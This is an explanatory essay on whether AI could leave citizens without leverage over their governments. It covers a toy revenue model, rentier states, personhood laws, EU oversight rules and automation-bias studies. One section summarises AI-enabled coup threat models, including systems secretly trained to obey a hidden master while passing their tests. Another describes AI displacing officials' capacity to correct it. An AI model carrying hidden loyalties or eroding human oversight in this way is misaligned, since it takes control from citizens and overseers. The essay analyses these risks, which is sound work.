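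Rulers also depend on the people who enforce their orders. To crush a large protest, a president needs thousands of police officers and soldiers, some of whom have relatives in the crowd and may refuse to shoot. That risk deters presidents from giving some orders. Caseworkers can similarly stall or leak an illegal instruction to cut off benefits. Armed drones and benefits software would carry out such orders unless someone had designed them not to.

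The law protects people only if they can use it, and AI systems that draft statutes, apply them and argue over them could make the law too complex for anyone to follow. A tenant facing eviction would need one AI to explain the rule to her and another to contest it, perhaps before a third that decided the case. She would still have the right to appeal, but she couldn't tell whether the appeal had been fair.

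None of this requires a hostile AI. The tax software, the drones and the legal software could all work exactly as intended.

Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the economy and to culture, and argue that losses in one area make the others harder to defend. For example, people without incomes can't pay for campaigns or newspapers. Tom Davidson doubts much of the argument but praises what it implies about culture. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he writes that culture has so far had to keep people economically productive, and therefore alive. A society whose culture discouraged work or having children would have become poor and weak. Once AI did the work, such a society could stay rich, so it would be under no pressure to change.

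### Why governments would automate anyway

A president who understood these risks might still automate the government. If a neighbouring country automates its army and can fight with a tenth of the soldiers, refusing to follow is dangerous. Machines would also be cheaper than officials, and they wouldn't strike or leak secrets. Each decision would have a sensible justification. The housing ministry would automate because it has a backlog, the tax authority because it has lost staff, and the army because its rival did, all without anyone asking voters whether they want a state that can do without them.

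Governments could agree to keep certain jobs for people, as they have agreed to limit some weapons, though each would have to trust the others to comply.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. In the relative kind, people lose influence compared with the machines and institutions around them but may live comfortably, perhaps better than now. In the absolute kind, they can no longer secure even their basic interests. The researchers liken people in that position to "cattle in an industrial farm" (quoted in Jedlička 2026, *Why do we need social singularity?*). Relative disempowerment would improve many people's lives, but like the tenants whom an algocrat houses, they would live well only as long as the government chose.

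### A toy model

A toy model makes it easier to see what the argument depends on. All its numbers are invented, and its government is completely selfish, unlike real governments.

The government collects revenue R, and a share s of that revenue depends on its citizens' work. Decent public services cost c. If the government doesn't provide them, there is a probability p that citizens withdraw their cooperation, by striking, emigrating or evading tax, and the government loses their share of the revenue. It pays for the services only if neglect would cost it more:

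p × s × R > c

If total revenue (R) is 100, services for citizens cost 20 (c), and neglecting citizens has a 0.5 probability (p) of losing the revenue they provide, the government's choice depends on their share of revenue. When that share is 70%, neglect would cost an expected 0.5 × 0.7 × 100 = 35, so the government pays for the services. If AI companies come to supply most of the revenue and the citizens' share falls to 10%, neglect costs only 5 and the government stops paying, even though it is no crueller than before. The switch happens at 40%, where the expected loss equals the cost of the services.

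Elections add another cost. Let q be the amount by which neglect raises the rulers' chance of losing office, and V the value they place on staying in it:

p × s × R + q × V > c

If q is 0.3 and V is 60, the threat of losing office is worth 18. Adding the 5 from lost revenue brings the total to 23, so the government pays for the services again.

| Situation | Loss from withdrawn cooperation | Loss from elections | Total | Does it spend 20 on services? |
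|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens supply 70% of revenue, no elections | 35 | 0 | 35 | Yes |
| The same, but robot police halve p | 17.5 | 0 | 17.5 | No |
| Citizens supply 10%, no elections | 5 | 0 | 5 | No |
| Citizens supply 10%, fair elections | 5 | 18 | 23 | Yes |
| Citizens supply 10%, manipulated elections cut q to 0.2 | 5 | 12 | 17 | No |

The second row shows that citizens can lose their leverage while they still produce most of the state's income, if the government becomes good enough at breaking strikes.

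In the model, the government's loss from neglecting its citizens depends on how much revenue they contribute, but people who make the argument usually talk about the citizens' share. If AI made the economy ten times larger, R would be 1,000, and citizens who supplied only 10% of it would contribute 100, up from 70 before. Neglecting them would cost an expected 50, so even a selfish government without elections would pay. The argument therefore needs the stronger assumption that people's work becomes worth little in absolute terms, not just compared with what the machines produce. That could happen if AI did nearly every job better and more cheaply.

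Growth would also make decent services more affordable. With revenue of 1,000, they would cost 2% of the budget. The government in the model would refuse to pay even that if it gained nothing in return, but most real leaders probably would pay, out of conviction or pride or because they have to live among their people. People therefore seem more likely to end up comfortable but without influence than destitute, at least at first.

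### Would rulers keep holding elections?

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, presents the optimistic view of the election term, arguing that people will still be able to vote, choose representatives and regulate AI. They could use those powers to redistribute the gains from automation, especially to those who lose their jobs. But in the model, elections make the rulers provide 20 in services they would rather keep. If the rulers no longer need anyone's cooperation, it isn't obvious why they would keep holding elections they might lose.

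Whether people would keep the vote depends partly on how they got it. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) uses a model from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson in which an elite decides how much wealth to share and everyone else can revolt. The elite shares just enough to make revolt not worthwhile, so no revolution takes place, but the threat of one determines how much people receive. That threat is temporary. People have least to lose from revolt during a recession, and they have little reason to trust a promise the elite makes then, because the elite could break it once the economy recovers. The elite can make its promise believable by granting something harder to take back, such as the right to vote or social rights in a constitution.

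Some historical evidence supports this. The same paper cites research by Aidt and Jensen, who found that between 1820 and 1938 European countries extended the vote when indicators of a revolutionary threat were high. In the 1880s, Germany's chancellor Bismarck instead gave workers social insurance while banning the party that was competing for their support, so they gained income without gaining much power.

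If rulers extended the vote because they feared the public, democracy might not last once that fear is gone. But a right that is hard to take back is useful because it survives after the danger to the elite has passed, and many countries have kept universal suffrage through long periods with no prospect of revolution. All of those countries still needed workers, soldiers and officials, however, and nobody knows how well a constitution would restrain rulers who needed none of them.

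### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares artificial general intelligence, AI that could do virtually any job, to oil. Steam engines and computers made workers more productive, so employing and educating more of them was profitable. Oil makes a government rich whether or not its people are educated. Drago and Laine expect advanced AI to resemble oil because it takes enormous capital to develop, a few companies and states will probably control it, and its owners won't need a large workforce to earn money from it.

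Drago and Laine argue that states and companies look after ordinary people for two reasons: people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and they can affect who stays in power, through votes or the threat of revolt. The first reason would disappear if AI did all the work. A common reply is that some jobs will survive because customers prefer humans, as parents do when choosing teachers for their children. Drago and Laine answer that the demand for teachers would remain, but the state would have no incentive to fund schools. In a democracy, however, parents' votes could supply that incentive, so the answer is convincing only where votes have stopped counting.

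*The Intelligence Curse* gives several reasons to expect the effect to be stronger with AI than with oil. Rulers of oil states have some reason to prepare their people for other work because the oil will run out, but AI won't run out and keeps improving. Oil states also need people to run the wells, the ministries and the army, jobs that AI could eventually take over. Competition between states would make it harder to share the proceeds, because a state that taxed its AI companies to pay everyone a basic income might fall behind states that didn't.

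Drago and Laine propose watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average revenue of OECD countries in 2022. Oil supplies about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine write that the intelligence curse is taking hold when ordinary countries' revenue starts to look like that of these oil producers.

This is useful to measure but is a poor warning sign. Norway has passed every threshold between 11.5% and 30%, yet its people are among the best treated in the world. Companies might also pay more tax because their human staff had become more productive. If a government did come to depend on a handful of AI companies for its revenue, the leverage that citizens lost would, in the toy model, pass to those companies' owners, who could threaten to withdraw 90% of the budget.

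One reader of *The Intelligence Curse* found its scenario implausible because it seems to assume that AI will become able to do every job and then stop improving before it becomes dangerous in other ways. This is a reasonable objection to the scenario as a forecast, but it matters less if AI improves so slowly that governments spend decades between those two stages, which nobody can rule out.

### What happened in countries that live on oil

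Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets most of its income from sources such as oil rather than from taxing its citizens. They have long disagreed about how such states treat people, and Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote at length, describe two opposing predictions. Some scholars expect rulers to buy off the whole population with generous welfare. Others expect a small elite to keep the money and leave everyone else in misery, because the elite can get rich without a working economy at home.

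Some autocrats with large resource incomes have provided for their people, while others have neglected them. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had natural resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and the autocrats who ruled them then were still in power decades later. In Oman, 159 of every 1,000 children died young in 1971. By 2010 the figure was 9, far below the Middle Eastern average of 32. In Equatorial Guinea the figure fell from 263 to 109, which was still worse than the average of 89 for sub-Saharan Africa. Most of the population still lived in abject poverty, while the president's small circle controlled the oil money.

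Advocates of the analogy between AI and rentier states sometimes leave out the good outcomes. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on the use of AI, names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as rentier states and says that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That claim is hard to reconcile with Oman's fall in child mortality, one of the fastest in the world.

Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threats rulers faced. They argue that oil-rich autocrats, if left to themselves, will keep the money and provide little welfare. Where revolt was a credible threat, as in most of the Gulf monarchies and especially Oman, rulers built welfare states to survive. This fits the toy model well, because Omanis weren't valuable to the state as taxpayers, but neglecting them still risked a revolt.

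Oil states give little reason to hope that rulers who don't depend on taxpayers will be kind. Drago and Laine think the threat of revolt would do even less to restrain a state with advanced AI. A ruler who gives in to a threat can go back on the deal later. With better surveillance, the state could detect almost any conspiracy early, and it could defeat an armed uprising with cheap autonomous drones. Drago and Laine may be underrating the rebels, who could also have drones, but a government that controls the data centres would start with a large advantage.

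The Democratic Republic of Congo is a weaker example than Drago and Laine suggest. They note that it has more than $24 trillion of untapped minerals, while an estimated 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. But untapped minerals bring in no revenue, and the World Bank, in the passage they quote, blames conflict, political upheaval and authoritarian rule. Mining supplies about a third of the state's revenue, roughly the same proportion as oil does in Norway, so comparing the two countries can't show what happens when a government depends more on resources. If anything, it shows that two governments with a similar dependence can treat people very differently.

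Norway is the most hopeful case, though at 30% it isn't strictly a rentier state. It puts its oil income into a fund now worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each resident. Steinar Holden, a Norwegian economist who has advised the finance ministry, cautions against treating his country as a model. Norway was already a stable democracy when companies found oil, and had been since 1905, with little corruption, working courts and a press that watched the government closely.

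Norway and Congo differ in too many ways to prove that good institutions made the difference, as a reader of Drago and Laine's essays objected. Any comparison between two countries has this problem, so research on a larger group is more useful. Masi and Ricciuti (2019), whose results Drago and Laine report, found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This is the best evidence here that voters can keep their power when a government needs less of their money, but it covers only money. Norway's government still needs Norwegians to teach, nurse, police and serve in the army, so its example doesn't show what happens when people lose those roles too.

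### A leader with a loyal machine

A leader might also take power away from the public deliberately. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a state, including an established democracy. They start from the premise that even dictators need people to drive the tanks, process the arrests and keep the electricity on, and that a coup can fail if enough of those people stay at home.

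A president who could replace those people with AI would no longer have to persuade them. The report describes three ways in which this could become possible:

- **Open loyalty to one person.** The president has the army and ministries adopt AI systems that follow the president's orders, even illegal ones. Each purchase could look like ordinary modernisation.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone at the company that builds the systems trains them to serve a hidden master. They pass their tests and work normally for years until that person needs them.
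- **Exclusive access.** A small group controls much more capable AI than anyone else has, and uses it to plan a coup, run propaganda or break into its opponents' computers.

The president in the first case wouldn't need to fire anyone on the day of the coup. The officials who might have refused would already have left, and the ministry wouldn't have replaced them because it had stopped hiring. A gradual loss of staff that nobody intended can therefore make a deliberate coup much easier.

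One of the main disputes about gradual disempowerment is whether these are separate dangers. Davidson thinks the most convincing versions of it reduce to one of two other problems, AI that doesn't do what people want or AI that does what only a small group wants. He accepts that people could lose power without any AI seeking it, but finds this much less worrying than AI that does seek it. Several commenters on *Gradual Disempowerment* agreed. One could see how the process would make shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians too powerful, but not how it would leave all of humanity powerless. If companies run by AI still have human owners, those owners should end up extremely rich and able to decide what the companies produce.

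A defender of the original argument could reply that owning or heading an institution gives only nominal power. British tax inspectors work for His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king doesn't decide what they collect or where the money goes. An AI designed to serve a ministry might similarly serve the ministry's own interests, such as its budget and targets, while the minister signs what it drafts. Niu expects something like this and writes that AI systems may become "the perfect bureaucrats" and shift decisions away from leaders without any coup.

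The comparison with kings has a weakness, though, because English kings noticed when they were losing power. Parliament fought Charles I for years before executing him, and James II fled from an invading army. People who hold real power usually fight to keep it, and a prime minister who saw it passing to software could order engineers to change the software. To lose power quietly, a leader would have to miss what was happening or think the loss was worthwhile. The second is quite possible, since some leaders would surely accept thirty years of wealth and easy government in exchange for leaving a machine in charge afterwards.

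The tenants in the housing example would be unneeded whether the housing ministry served its own targets or a president for life, so it would hardly matter to them which side is right. It would matter to anyone trying to prevent that outcome, because a slow drift, unlike a coup, has no culprit whom courts and generals can stop.

### Would people just let it happen?

The main criticism of 2026 came from Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, who argues that accounts of a gradual loss of human influence don't properly explain how society would get from today to a state that doesn't need its people. These accounts describe many feedback loops, but only ones that make matters worse. They portray a public that looks on and doesn't organise as it loses influence, in a world in which every country follows much the same path.

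People would probably object, judging by how they reacted to earlier machines. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Jedlička sees early signs of the same reaction to AI in hunger strikes, in attempts to sabotage training data and in the Hollywood strike of 2023, in which writers demanded limits on its use. He points out that many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled and may be better at organising than the weavers were. He can imagine two hostile camps, one of people whose livelihoods depend on AI and the other of people who have lost theirs to it.

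Countries would also differ. He expects the European Union, with its stronger protections for workers, to absorb job losses more easily than the United States. China's Communist Party could slow or redirect the technology by command. A process that Kulveit and colleagues describe as global might stall in some places and continue in others.

Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean the point at which people's reactions to the expected arrival of very advanced AI become strong enough to change how it develops. This could happen before such AI exists. Citizens who believed a prediction that AI would make them powerless would vote, strike or riot, which might keep the prediction from coming true. One commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* made a similar point, asking what would stop politicians from winning elections by complaining that "everyone is starving while we build gold statues in favor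 of AI gods."

This objection gives strong reason to doubt that the public would do nothing, but weaker reason to doubt that it would lose. The machine-breakers were defeated, and as Jedlička says, their direct impact was often short-lived. He also notes that suppressing an uprising can entrench the existing order for decades. Earlier protesters had leverage because employers needed workers and governments needed soldiers to suppress protests, and automation would weaken that leverage. Jedlička also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupted them.

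Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, offers one mechanism that could keep people from reacting in time. Governments tend to deal with visible crises and neglect slow problems. Sahoo argues that AI would make this worse in three connected steps:

1. AI systems that choose what people see favour alarming short-term events, so governments spend their money and attention on those.
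2. Staff who plan for the long term get moved to emergencies or leave. After enough crises, the government no longer has people who could question the AI's recommendations.
3. The AI keeps applying the values that its developers gave it years earlier, and nobody left in the government has the skill to change them.

Elections would continue and representatives would still approve the budget, but AI systems would already have made the important choices. A housing ministry, for example, might spend ten years responding to urgent scandals, and by the end no one on its staff would ever have assessed an eviction without the software.

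Sahoo ran a computer simulation of this process. Within 15 to 20 years, human capacity fell too low to recover. The usual safeguards, such as procedures for contesting decisions, delayed this to between 25 and 35 years but did not prevent it. These numbers are a poor guide to when it might happen in a real country. They come from equations that already contain the feedback loops Sahoo proposes, and Sahoo didn't fit them to data from any government. A different assumption about how fast ministries can retrain people could presumably remove the collapse.

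The first two steps are believable without the simulation, because officials do neglect slow problems and skills do fade when nobody uses them. But Sahoo also writes that institutions have historically aimed to maximise human welfare, which is much too generous, judging by the history of Robodebt. And the mechanism only partly answers Jedlička. It explains why officials might fail to notice a slow loss of power, but losing jobs is a highly visible crisis that the public would probably notice.

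AI might also help people notice. Some commenters on the original paper argued that if everyone had an assistant that reliably did what they wanted, they could ask it where current policies were leading and what to do about them. Since nobody wants to end up powerless, they said, the assistants would help people coordinate to avoid it. Another commenter doubted that this would be enough, because the same person can want conflicting things. A voter might want robot police to make her street safe this year and also want a police force that could refuse to fire on her in twenty years. An assistant that did what she asked by following her most immediate wish would help her campaign for the robots.

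In the same discussion, one of the paper's co-authors agreed that much of the argument needed more detail, especially on how gradual disempowerment relates to a sudden takeover. The co-author thought gradual disempowerment makes a sudden takeover more likely, and expected trouble to begin if governments granted AI systems legal rights. Until then, AI systems can't own the companies that pay a government's taxes or vote in its elections, so any leverage citizens lose has to go to other people first.

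## Do laws keep humans in charge of government decisions?

The law keeps software out of political office almost everywhere, but it does much less to ensure that the people in office make decisions themselves. The European Union has the most detailed rules on this, but its main rule on human oversight will not apply until December 2027. Hardly any binding rules of this kind cover military decisions. Where officials must approve what software recommends, some catch its mistakes and others approve nearly everything, depending largely on how they work.

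### Who may hold office

Constitutions rarely mention machines, but their requirements for holding office exclude them. The US Constitution, for example, requires a senator to be at least 30 and to have been a citizen for nine years, and software has no citizenship. Similar requirements kept VIC off the ballot in Wyoming and are why the decree on Diella made Rama responsible for it.

Legal personhood alone would not get an AI into office. Companies are legal persons that can own property and sue people, but no company can sit in the Senate.

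Some US states have nonetheless passed laws to deny AI personhood. Idaho's has been in force since July 1, 2022, according to Orrick's *U.S. AI Law Tracker*. North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Idaho's law also denies personhood to animals and "environmental elements", and Utah's list includes bodies of water, weather and astronomical objects. Legislators seem to have worried at least as much about campaigns to give rights to lakes and rivers as about AI.

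It is unclear whether Tennessee has joined them. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts it as the fourth state to pass such a law, but The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) still listed the state's bill as pending in late June. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. Ohio's bill, still pending in June, would declare AI "nonsentient" and stop it from owning property, marrying or leading a business (Strohacker, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, 2025). Both articles call such declarations about consciousness premature, since a legislature can't settle a scientific question by voting on it. But a state can deny AI personhood without taking a position on consciousness, as Idaho did.

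These laws matter more for property than for public office, because they stop an AI from owning companies. But the law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that under some American company laws, a person could set up a company, write into its founding agreement that software makes its decisions, and then withdraw, leaving the software in charge of a legal person. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept this. Ohio's ban on AI business leaders seems aimed at such arrangements, whereas Idaho's law only denies personhood to the software itself.

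None of these laws would stop a mayor from doing whatever a chatbot recommends. They regulate who holds power in name, so any protection against software that holds power in practice has to come from rules about how officials make decisions.

### The right to a human decision

The best-known rule of this kind is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly serious way, as refusing them a benefit clearly does.

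The right has three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it and protects the person's rights and interests. Governments mostly rely on the third. In Germany, for example, an authority can issue a fully automatic decision only if a law allows it and the decision leaves no room for discretion or judgment. Software could therefore calculate a fixed fee, but an official would have to decide whether a family's hardship justifies waiving it.

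A ministry could also try to avoid Article 22 by having an official click "approve" at the end, so that the decision is no longer "solely" automated. Guidelines from European data protection authorities require the person's involvement to be more than a token gesture, and the person must have the authority and competence to change the result. If an official routinely applies the software's output without influencing it, the decision still counts as solely automated.

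Courts have taken a similar view. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case involving SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank relied heavily on it. That year, an appeal court in Amsterdam found that Uber staff's part in deactivating some drivers' accounts had been little more than symbolic.

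In both cases, the judges examined what had determined the decision rather than who had formally made it. That is encouraging for people whose benefits a program has cut off, but someone has to bring the case, and applicants rarely know how long an official looked at their file. Article 22 also protects only individuals, so a company that lost a tender because of a faulty evaluation could not use it. Citizens could not use it against software that drafts a budget either, because a budget isn't a decision about any one of them.

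A rule like this would have been an obstacle to Robodebt, which automated debt calculations without a valid legal basis. It would have done less to prevent the Dutch tax authority's harsh repayment demands, since officials could have made the same demands by hand.

### What the AI Act asks of an overseer

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its strictest duties on systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires companies to design these systems so that a person can oversee them. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the overseer must be able to:

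- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard its output

The overseer must also be able to reverse a result and stop the system safely. When a system identifies people from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although laws on policing and borders can waive this requirement.

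An annex to the Act lists the high-risk uses, which include deciding who gets public benefits or healthcare, assessing asylum and visa applications, and certain uses in policing, schools and courts. Evaluating tenders, drafting laws and advising a cabinet aren't on the list, so even if Albania were already in the EU, Diella could evaluate every public contract there without coming under Article 14. The Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

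The wording of Article 14 is sensible, but it mostly regulates the product. A company can meet the requirement on automation bias by training users and putting a warning on the screen, while the ministry that bought the software gives officials more files than they can properly review. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) criticises the law for concentrating on the companies that supply AI, when automation bias also comes from how systems are designed and the context in which people use them. Another article requires the ministry to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it doesn't set a minimum time for each case.

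These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU published an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the annex, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Until then, someone who loses a benefit because of faulty software will have to rely on Article 22 and national law. Systems already in use may take even longer to comply, since the original Act gave those used by public authorities until August 2030.

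The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has written a treaty on AI that countries outside the EU can also join. Governments that join must provide adequate transparency and oversight, and must ensure procedural safeguards for people whose rights an AI system significantly affects. Each government can largely choose how to do this, and the treaty contains nothing as specific as the list in Article 14. It does not cover national defence.

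The treaty takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The EU, which is not a member of the Council, ratified it on May 15, 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Albania became the 21st signatory on June 15. Signing does not yet bind it to the treaty's rules, and a June table of the parties in the Dutch government's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists no ratification by Albania.

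### What Trump and Xi agreed

Donald Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. The next day, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Later in the interview, he described the agreement more narrowly, saying that neither country should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement.

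China's account of the meeting is vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control, but it mentions no agreement about military decisions. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how such an agreement would work.

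When Xi visited Washington in September, China and the United States agreed in writing to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. These measures could help if one side's software did something alarming, but none of the published points requires a human to control a weapon.

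Xi and President Joe Biden had earlier reached a firmer understanding on nuclear weapons, agreeing in Lima in November 2024 that humans must keep control of any decision to use them (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

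It is still a political statement and not a treaty, with no inspections and no penalty for breaking it. But it is clear about which decision a human must make, and neither government has an obvious reason to want a machine to make that decision. The statement doesn't cover the software that informs the decision. A president with ten minutes to respond to a warning of incoming missiles controls the launch, but may have no way to check the program that produced the warning.

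Bessent's version is much easier to satisfy. If Petraeus is right that a human made the final decision on the strike in Minab, the United States could fight the same campaign again without violating the agreement Bessent described. To prevent another strike like the one in Minab, an agreement would have to cover what the human checks before approving a target.

### Do officials catch the software's mistakes?

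All these rules assume that a person who can overrule a machine will do so when it is wrong. Psychologists began testing this in aviation. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students monitored instruments in a simulated flight, some of them with a computer that was usually right. Students with the computer missed about 41% of the events it failed to point out, compared with 3% for students working without it. When the computer recommended something wrong, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though other instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

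The simulator experiment tested students, and the most relevant experiment on officials had a different result. For *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked people in the Netherlands to make decisions about teachers' jobs. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Some were told that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. In three studies, of 605 people, 904 people and 1,345 civil servants, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert.

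In the second study, people followed advice from either an algorithm or an expert more readily when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's group. The civil servants didn't do this. They took part soon after the childcare benefits affair, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect the scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination.

This is good evidence that officials don't defer to advice just because it comes from an algorithm. It doesn't show that they check the advice well, because someone can defer equally to software and to experts and be wrong both times. The civil servants were also answering a survey, with no backlog and no manager asking why they had rejected the official score.

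Results in real offices have varied greatly. From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the category, but the Panoptykon Foundation's *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015) reports that they did so in 0.58% of cases. It points to a lack of time and to clerks' fear of having to justify a change to their superiors. The software probably wasn't accurate enough to explain so few changes, since it sorted people using a short computerised questionnaire.

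Staff at a child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did much better. Software gave each report a risk score, and a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the software when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's permission to overrule it. They could compare the score with the caller's account and the family's records.

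Overruling the software more often doesn't always improve decisions. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, Albright (2019) studied bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges could depart from a recommendation based on a defendant's risk score. Judges overruled lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores. Their discretion made the outcomes less equal, as Zarsky's argument for automation would predict.

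People can also fail to notice that the software discriminates. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy make hiring or lending decisions with an AI's recommendation. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. This casts serious doubt on whether a human reviewer would correct exchange rates like GPT-4o's. The bias shows up only across many cases, and the reviewer sees one file at a time.

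### Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, concludes from evidence like this that oversight rules can do harm. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies from around the world. His argument runs as follows:

1. The policies assume that people can spot and correct an algorithm's errors.
2. Research suggests that people mostly can't do this reliably.
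3. The policies nevertheless make it easier to adopt a flawed or controversial algorithm, because its defenders can say that a human makes the final decision.
4. When the algorithm causes harm, the agency and the supplier can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error.

A Wisconsin court case illustrates the third step. Eric Loomis challenged his prison sentence because the judge had seen a risk score from COMPAS, a commercial program whose workings are secret. In 2016 the state's Supreme Court allowed judges to keep using such scores, partly because a judge could disregard them. It also required a written warning to judges about the program's limitations. The court had no evidence that judges who read the warning would know which scores to disregard.

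Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it must show that using one is appropriate and that its plan for human oversight works in practice. The public could then review this evidence.

His second step is too sweeping, because the Allegheny staff did catch errors and the Dutch civil servants didn't favour the algorithm. The rest of his argument still holds if oversight works only sometimes, because a law that requires just "a human" treats the Polish job centres and the Allegheny hotline as equally safe, and the Polish arrangement will often be cheaper for a ministry.

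### What makes oversight work

Defenders of human oversight can accept most of this and reply that governments have tried oversight under bad conditions. To oversee software properly, an official needs enough time to read the file, information that doesn't come from the software, the authority to overrule it without being punished, and a duty to give reasons. The Polish clerks lacked time and feared their superiors, while the Allegheny staff had independent information and used it.

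Some experiments support the reply. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick returned to the simulated flight and told some participants that they would have to justify their performance. Those who had to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer of the errors that automation causes. A duty to give reasons might affect officials similarly.

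Requiring officials to think before they see the recommendation may also help. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, had 199 people make decisions with an AI that was sometimes wrong. Participants who had to decide first, wait for the AI's advice, or ask for it followed wrong advice less often than those who simply received the advice with an explanation. They also liked these designs less, so a ministry that chose its software by staff preference might well remove the most useful safeguard.

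Telling people about automation bias seems to do little to prevent it. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed decades of research and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent the bias, which affects experts as well as beginners. This is discouraging for the part of Article 14 under which overseers should "remain aware" of it. They also found that people monitor machines worst when other tasks compete for their attention, as happens in most government offices.

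A duty to give reasons is a weaker safeguard now that language models write well, because the software that recommends refusing a benefit can also draft a convincing explanation, and an official can sign both without examining the file. The duty would be more effective if officials had to write down their own view of the file before seeing the recommendation, or name the document that decided the case.

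### Three hundred refusals a day

Suppose a benefits office in an EU country uses software to assess applications. It grants the clear cases automatically and sends the refusals to an official, who approves 300 a day. If she works for eight hours without a break, she has:

480 minutes ÷ 300 = 1.6 minutes, or 96 seconds, for each refusal

In that time she can read the software's summary and perhaps open one document, but she can't phone the applicant or work out whether a missing payslip matters.

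The office would probably describe this as a human decision. Under Article 22, a court could disagree, and it would consider how often she changes a result and whether she has the authority and time to do so. If it found that her approval was only a token gesture, the office would need a law that authorised automatic refusals and protected applicants. Such a law might serve applicants better than her signature does now, because the office would have to admit that software had refused them, and they could ask for someone to review the file properly.

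Article 14 would be easier to satisfy. From December 2027, the software will have to let her understand and override its output and switch the software off, but it could still send her 300 files a day. The duty to give overseers the necessary support is more promising because a court could decide that 96 seconds per file isn't enough, though no court has interpreted that duty yet.

If 5% of the software's refusals are mistakes, 15 people a day lose a benefit they should have received. If the official changes results as rarely as the Polish clerks did, she will overturn fewer than two refusals a day. Even if all of those were mistakes, more than 13 wrong refusals a day will still go out, or about 2,900 in a year of 220 working days.

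To give every refusal 15 minutes, the office would need 75 hours of work a day, or nine or ten officials instead of one. That would cost much of the money the software was supposed to save, and a finance ministry would probably object. But this comparison slightly understates the software's savings, since it has also handled all the applications it granted.

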